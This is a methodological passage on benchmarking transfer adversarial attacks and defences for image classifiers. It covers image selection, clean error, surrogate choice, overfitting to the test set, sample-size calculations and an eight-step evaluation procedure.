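Papers usually cite a low transfer rate as evidence that a defence works, but the choice of test images alone can produce one. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested attacks on 496 images that all five of their classifiers had labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. They wanted images far from the decision boundaries so that random changes would seldom fool the classifiers. This suits a study of attacks, and they tested no defences. But on such images the second-highest class probability is at most about 2% of the highest, and an undefended network can look well defended. In Ozbulak and colleagues' study, PGD seldom fooled even an ordinary VGG-16 on the images where this ratio was lowest. A defence with a 10% transfer rate on high-confidence images in one paper may be no better than an undefended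 model with a 35% rate on ordinary images in another.

Clean error and the choice of surrogate can also each change how robust a defence appears. Fenaux and colleagues compared undefended models with defended ones from RobustBench. The table gives their results for VNI-FGSM, which extends MI-FGSM. The defended surrogate is the model that ranked in the middle under direct attack.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Error of undefended targets | Error of defended targets |
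|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | No attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

With the defended surrogate on ImageNet, the defended models have a higher total error after the attack than the undefended models (36.4% against 34.8%), but their error was also higher before it. The attack adds 8.1 points to the error of the defended models and 10.6 points to that of the undefended models, so the defended models are more robust by this measure. Fenaux and colleagues call the total error "accuracy degradation", and a reader who took the 36.4% for the fall in accuracy would overstate the attack's effect more than four times.

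On CIFAR-10 the choice of surrogate matters much more. Examples from undefended surrogates leave a gap of 70 points between undefended and defended targets, while examples from the defended surrogate leave almost none. Most transfer benchmarks use only undefended surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues conclude that such tests greatly underestimate the danger to defended models. A reasonable comparison lets the attacker use the more damaging surrogate against each kind of target. The error rates are then 85.6% for undefended models and 29.5% for defended ones on CIFAR-10, and 58.2% and 36.4% on ImageNet, so the defended models are still clearly safer against this attack. The difference isn't purely the effect of the defences, because the two groups contain different networks (12 undefended and 66 defended on CIFAR-10).

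A defence can also change which images are easy to attack, so its measured benefit can depend heavily on how the experimenter chose the images. Suppose an attack fools an undefended model on 400 of 1,000 images. It fools the defended version on 300, of which 150 are among those 400 and 150 are new. The defence has lowered the transfer rate from 40% to 30%. If someone instead tests only on the 400 images that fooled the undefended model, perhaps to make the test harder, the undefended model has a rate of 100% and the defended one 37.5%. The defence then appears to lower the rate by 62.5 points instead of 10.

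The same selection would make even an undefended model look more robust than it is. Suppose the experimenter retrains the undefended network from new starting weights, and the attack again fools it on 400 of the 1,000 images, but only 300 of these are among the original 400. On the selected set, the retrained copy would have a rate of 75%, compared with 100% for the original network, even though the attack fools both equally often on the full set. Including such a copy in the experiment is a simple way to detect the problem.

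In a fair test, the defended and undefended models differ only in the defence. If the defence needs extra data or a larger network, the undefended model should get them too. Both models receive the same adversarial images, and at least one of the surrogates used to make them has a similar defence. The experimenter chooses the source images without looking at either model's results under attack. If the filter keeps only images that both models classify correctly, the paper should also give each model's clean error on the full set. McNemar's test then applies as before, with the two models in place of the two attacks.

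The experimenter should also save the adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Many studies test examples with fractional pixel values, which common file formats cannot store. Petrov and Hospedales point out that rounding these values to whole numbers can undo an attack. Rounding changes each value by at most half a unit, which matters little with a budget of 16/255 but is half the budget at 1/255.

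### Questions to ask about a published rate

- Who chose the source images, and did the choice depend on any model's confidence or on earlier attack results?
- Which images are in the denominator, and how many of them does the target get wrong without an attack?
- Which weights and training data did the surrogate and the target use, and how did the experimenter resize the images?
- What were the budget, the number of steps and the computing cost per image?
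- How many separate images does the rate rest on, and does the stated uncertainty cover a new draw of images or only repeated runs on the same ones?
- If the paper claims that one attack beats another, did both run on the same images against the same targets, and on how many images did only one of them succeed?
- If the paper claims that a defence works, how did an undefended version of the same network do on the same files, and did the attacker also try a defended surrogate?
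- Does the conclusion depend on the size of the rate, or only on the order of the attacks or defences?

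## Building a benchmark that reduces the problem

Readers could answer most of these questions if a shared benchmark published its images, its filter and its result for every image. Since 2023, several groups have proposed rules for testing transfer attacks, but these mostly concern the attacks and the models.

### Published guidelines

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks on classifiers with secret internals. They recommend running each attack until its success rate stops rising, and giving competing attacks equal computing time instead of an equal number of steps. Comparing attacks by time can reverse their ranking. In their targeted tests, the attack MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but it is nearly twice as fast and did better when both ran for 30 minutes per batch of images.

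Suya and colleagues also want researchers to include harder settings, by which they mean targeted attacks, small perturbation budgets and adversarially trained targets. They don't list harder images. They criticise evaluations for ignoring how success varies across examples, but their recommendations for comparing attacks don't address this variation.

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks on 18 target models of four types and found that the choice of models could change or even reverse the attacks' ranking. They propose three ways to score an example, all of which vary the targets but not the inputs: test it against the averaged output of all the targets, count how many targets it fools, or count it as a success only if it fools every target.

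Their source images were 5,000 random ImageNet validation images that all seven of their surrogates classified correctly. At least 11 of the 18 targets were not used in this filter, so some images that those targets misclassify even without an attack probably count as transfers. The paper describes spiking networks, which pass information in discrete pulses, as the weakest models, and errors on unattacked images could be part of the reason.

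*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) is the most systematic evaluation, covering 23 attacks and 11 defences. It identifies two problems with earlier work: researchers often failed to compare similar attacks under equal settings, and they judged how visible an attack was by a single limit on the size of the change.

The first problem had produced at least one wrong ranking. The VT and DI attacks both average the gradient over randomly altered copies of the image. From Inception v3 to ResNet-50, VT had a transfer rate of 68.6% with 20 copies, compared with 65.4% for DI with one copy. When DI also used 20 copies, its rate rose to 76.5%.

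Zhao and colleagues end with five recommendations:

- plot the transfer rate against the number of steps;
- use equal settings for similar attacks;
- measure visibility in several ways;
- test an attack against others of its type before combining it with them;
- design defences with a variety of attacks in mind.

None of these concerns the source images. They drew their own 5,000 at random, five per class, from validation images that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. Using equal numbers keeps a few classes from dominating the result. In several classes, however, fewer than five images passed the filter, so the classes the networks find hardest have slightly less weight.

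In the February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues recommend using updated model weights, saving image files and reporting computing costs. They also advise comparing attacks only with others of the same type. They describe the ImageNet-compatible set as widely used but give no advice on choosing images.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests defences against attackers with full access to the model, so it does not measure transfer, but it leaves fewer choices to the experimenter. It fixes the datasets, the perturbation budgets and the attack. Its software takes a model, a dataset name and a perturbation type, and loads the test images itself, so someone who submits a defence doesn't have to pick any. The organisers also repeat the evaluation independently. Their other rules concern the models. For example, they exclude classifiers that give random answers, because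 standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness.

A benchmark needs to keep both the image files and their preparation constant. In 2022 RobustBench corrected its test on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, by no longer resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. This swapped the top two models. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that the RobustBench leaderboard also contains no undefended models, so readers can't see how an ordinary network would have done on the same images.

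Two works address the choice of inputs. Li and colleagues promise to publish a list of file names for TA-Bench. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* cites earlier evidence that the measured success of a defence may differ "remarkably" depending on the subset of ImageNet validation images, and it offers a dataset and difficulty measures for fairer tests. The later guidelines did not make this a rule.

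### A fixed test set or a fresh one

With one fixed public test set, researchers can compare a new attack with an old one image by image, and can reuse the old attack's results if someone has stored them. But people also tune their attacks on the same images. If someone tries many settings and keeps the best, those settings will score well partly because they happen to suit those 1,000 images.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of an attack that are all equally good, and any two versions differ in outcome on 8% of the images. The difference between two versions then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.08/1{,}000}$, or 0.9 points, and each version contributes half of the variance. The best of 20 random draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will appear to beat the average one by about

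$$1.87 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.08}{2 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points. This lead would disappear on new images. Trying 100 versions instead of 20 raises it only to 1.6 points, while using 5,000 images lowers it to 0.5. Fitting of this kind can't explain a lead of 20 points, but it could explain many leads of one or two.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether published transfer attacks do worse on fresh images than on the usual 1,000. Evidence from related problems is mixed. Researchers have tuned ordinary classifiers on the same ImageNet validation images for years, and accuracy falls on newly collected images. But each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones, whereas overfitting to the old images would have made the gains on the new ones smaller. The new images were probably harder, since picking the easiest candidates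 restored the old accuracies almost exactly. This is only partly reassuring for transfer, because chance differences between models are about seven times smaller on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images than on 1,000.

RobustBench's organisers raise two concerns about overfitting but report no measurements for either. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become fitted to two defended models that everyone used for testing. The project's notes also say that existing models "may have overfitted to ImageNet-C". They offer a newer set of corrupted images as a check, although the leaderboard still ranks models by ImageNet-C.

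A direct test of whether newer attacks are fitted to the ImageNet-compatible set would run them and MI-FGSM on both that set and a fresh sample, with the same models. If the newer attacks' lead over MI-FGSM shrank on the fresh images, fitting would be one explanation. The comparison would have to use images with similar margins, because one attack's lead over another also changes with the difficulty of the images.

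A hidden test set, like the one in the 2017 competition, more reliably prevents tuning. But it needs an organiser willing to run everyone's code for years, and outsiders can't examine the images on which an attack failed. Entrants who submit frequently would also gradually learn which settings suit the hidden images.

The most practical arrangement is probably to use a fixed public set for development and the main comparison, then confirm the result on one fresh random draw. Rates on the fresh draw can't be compared image by image with those in older papers. Running the main competitors on the same draw allows a direct comparison with them, which matters most.

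### A procedure in eight steps

1. State the population that the images should represent, such as the ImageNet validation set or the profile pictures on a particular site. This keeps readers from applying the rate to other kinds of input. It costs nothing when the aim is to rank attacks on an existing dataset. For a risk estimate it can be the most expensive step, because someone may have to collect and label new pictures.

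2. Publish an identifier for every source image, along with the filter, the models used in the filter and the method of resizing. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets other groups confirm that they have exactly the same pixels. This prevents unnoticed differences between papers that claim to use the same set, and costs little more than a text file.

3. Store the label that every model gives to every image before and after each attack. Readers can then change the denominator, run a paired test or remove an image that turns out to have a wrong label, none of which is possible with percentages alone. Suppose a benchmark runs 20 attacks on 5,000 images with ten models, each as both surrogate and target. That makes a million adversarial images and ten million labels. At two bytes each, the labels take up 20 megabytes. The images would need about 150 gigabytes uncompressed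 at 224 by 224 pixels, so a small group may have to publish only some of them.

4. Report a main transfer rate with its denominator, and beside it the rise over the clean error on the same images. This prevents ordinary mistakes from passing for successful attacks, and it costs one run of each target on the unchanged images. In Zhao and colleagues' results, PGD has a success rate of 22.1% against one adversarially trained model, which gets 22.2% of the images wrong without any attack. All but one of the other attacks add less than 4 points. The exception, a version of an attack called RFA that uses an adversarially trained surrogate, adds about 40. (These results also make it more likely that clean error explains why so many attacks scored close to 40% on AT in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.)

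5. Report the rate separately for images with small, medium and large margins, using reference models that are not among the targets. Readers can then reweight the results to another mix, and an unusually easy test set can't make an attack look strong. The cost is precision. With 1,500 images, a 95% interval around a rate of 50% extends 2.5 points either way, but for a group of 500 it extends 4.4.

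6. Give an interval for every rate and for every difference that the paper relies on. This prevents readers from taking chance variation for progress. The stored results make the calculation quick, though the authors may have to give up some of their claims.

7. Repeat the main comparison on a second dataset. An attack may exploit something peculiar to the first, such as the size of its images or the way its creators chose them. The second set should preferably have the same classes, so that the same trained models can be used and only the images change. A dataset with other classes needs other models, which adds the cost of finding or training them and makes any difference harder to interpret.

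8. Fix the attack's settings, then draw a fresh random sample from the stated population and run the attack and its main competitors once more. This detects fitting to the public set. It roughly doubles the computing time for those attacks, and it works only if the authors report the result whatever it is. They should announce the sampling rule beforehand, since someone who can redraw until the result looks good has gained nothing from a fresh sample.

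### How many images a small difference needs

Suppose the true transfer rates of two attacks are 62% and 60%. A study has 80% power if it would find a significant difference, at the usual 5% level, in 80% of repetitions with new random images. When both attacks run on the same images, the number needed depends mostly on how often their outcomes differ. Let $d$ be the share of images on which exactly one attack succeeds, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the two rates. The number of images is about

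$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If only the first attack succeeds on 5% of the images and only the second succeeds on 3%, then $d = 0.08$ and $\delta = 0.02$, and the study needs about 1,570 images. The exact version of the paired test needs slightly more.

If each attack runs on its own random set, the number of images in each set is about

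$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1 - p_A) + p_B(1 - p_B)\,]}{\delta^2},$$

which is about 9,300 for $p_A = 0.62$ and $p_B = 0.60$. The two sets together contain nearly twelve times as many images as the shared one.

| Design | Images for 62% against 60% | Images for 61% against 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Shared images, outcomes differ on 4% | 780 | 3,100 |
| Shared images, outcomes differ on 8% | 1,570 | 6,300 |
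| Shared images, outcomes differ on 16% | 3,100 | 12,600 |
| Separate sets, images in each | 9,300 | 37,500 |

A study on the usual 1,000 images has only about a 61% chance of detecting a 2-point lead between two attacks that differ on 8% of outcomes. The 8% may be optimistic, since the share was 16% in Korgialas and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on deepfake detectors. A pilot run on a few hundred images would give a rough value of $d$ for the attacks being compared.

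Comparing a new attack with many others requires even more images. For 12 comparisons, the strictest threshold of the Holm–Bonferroni correction raises the number needed from 1,570 to about 2,700.

### The cost of more images

Running attacks on several thousand images can be slow, and researchers with little hardware might object that such a benchmark excludes them. At the speeds Liang and colleagues measured, BSR takes 19 minutes for 1,570 images and L2T takes about three and a half hours. Comparing the two on separate sets of 9,300 images would take almost 23 hours, but less than four on the shared set, so the paired design saves far more time than a smaller sample would.

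Running time grows quickly as a benchmark adds attacks and surrogates. A hundred attacks as slow as L2T would need about 15 days for 1,570 images on one surrogate, and each further surrogate would take as long again. Adding target models takes much less time, because each target only has to classify the existing adversarial images. At Suya and colleagues' 30 minutes per batch, each attack would take longer, about eight hours for 1,570 images if a batch held 100 (an invented figure).

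Sample sizes of this order are already common. Zhao and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and TA-Bench all use 5,000 images, which is enough to detect a 2-point difference between two attacks with 80% power if their outcomes differ on no more than about a quarter of the images.

A small group can also save time by using the large sample only when two attacks have similar transfer rates. A few hundred images are enough to show that one attack is 20 points better than another. The group should set the size of the large sample in advance, because adding images until a difference becomes significant produces too many false positives.

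### When the attacker chooses the image

Another objection is that an average over random images is the wrong measure of danger, since a real attacker will choose the images that work best. How serious this is depends on how freely the attacker can choose. The average is a reasonable measure for someone who must use a particular image, such as his own face, if the test images resemble it. It is also suitable for comparing attacks in general.

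An average even gives the right answer for an attacker who picks images at random and can keep trying. If the transfer rate is 5% and the attacker submits 20 random images, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

This holds even if some images are much easier than others, because each randomly picked image has the same 5% chance of success. A seemingly harmless transfer rate can therefore be dangerous for a service that allows 19 failed attempts.

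Levy and colleagues showed that an attacker who can rank the images first will do much better. A benchmark meant to estimate risk should therefore follow their advice and report both the average rate and the rate among, say, the top-ranked 5% of examples. The ranking has to come from models available to the attacker, not from results on the target.

The attack with the highest average success rate may not be the best for an attacker who can choose which images to use. Suppose attack A fools the target on 30% of images, but the attacker can't predict which ones. Attack B fools it on only 20% of images overall, but on 90% of the 5% ranked most likely to succeed. An attacker who needs just one success should use B, even though A would rank higher in a table of average success rates.

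Croce and colleagues' leaderboard already combines a worst case with an average. AutoAttack runs up to four attacks on each image and counts the image as a failure for the model if any of them works. The leaderboard then averages over the images. Taking the worst case suits an attacker who can see the target's internals and check each attempt. In a transfer attack, the attacker can't tell which of the four examples will work, so counting the best one overstates the chance of success unless the attacker can submit all four.

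An attacker can't always tell when to stop optimizing an attack on an image. Suya and colleagues found that success on the target often kept rising long after the adversarial examples fooled all of the attacker's own models. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the attacker's models kept growing. A benchmark should therefore fix the stopping rule in advance, as it does the ranking rule.

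Measuring the top group precisely takes many more images, since the top 5% of 1,570 is only about 78. To get 500 images in that group, the experimenter would need to start with 10,000. Levy and colleagues' method scores finished adversarial examples, so the experimenter would have to attack all 10,000 images but try only the top 500 on the target.
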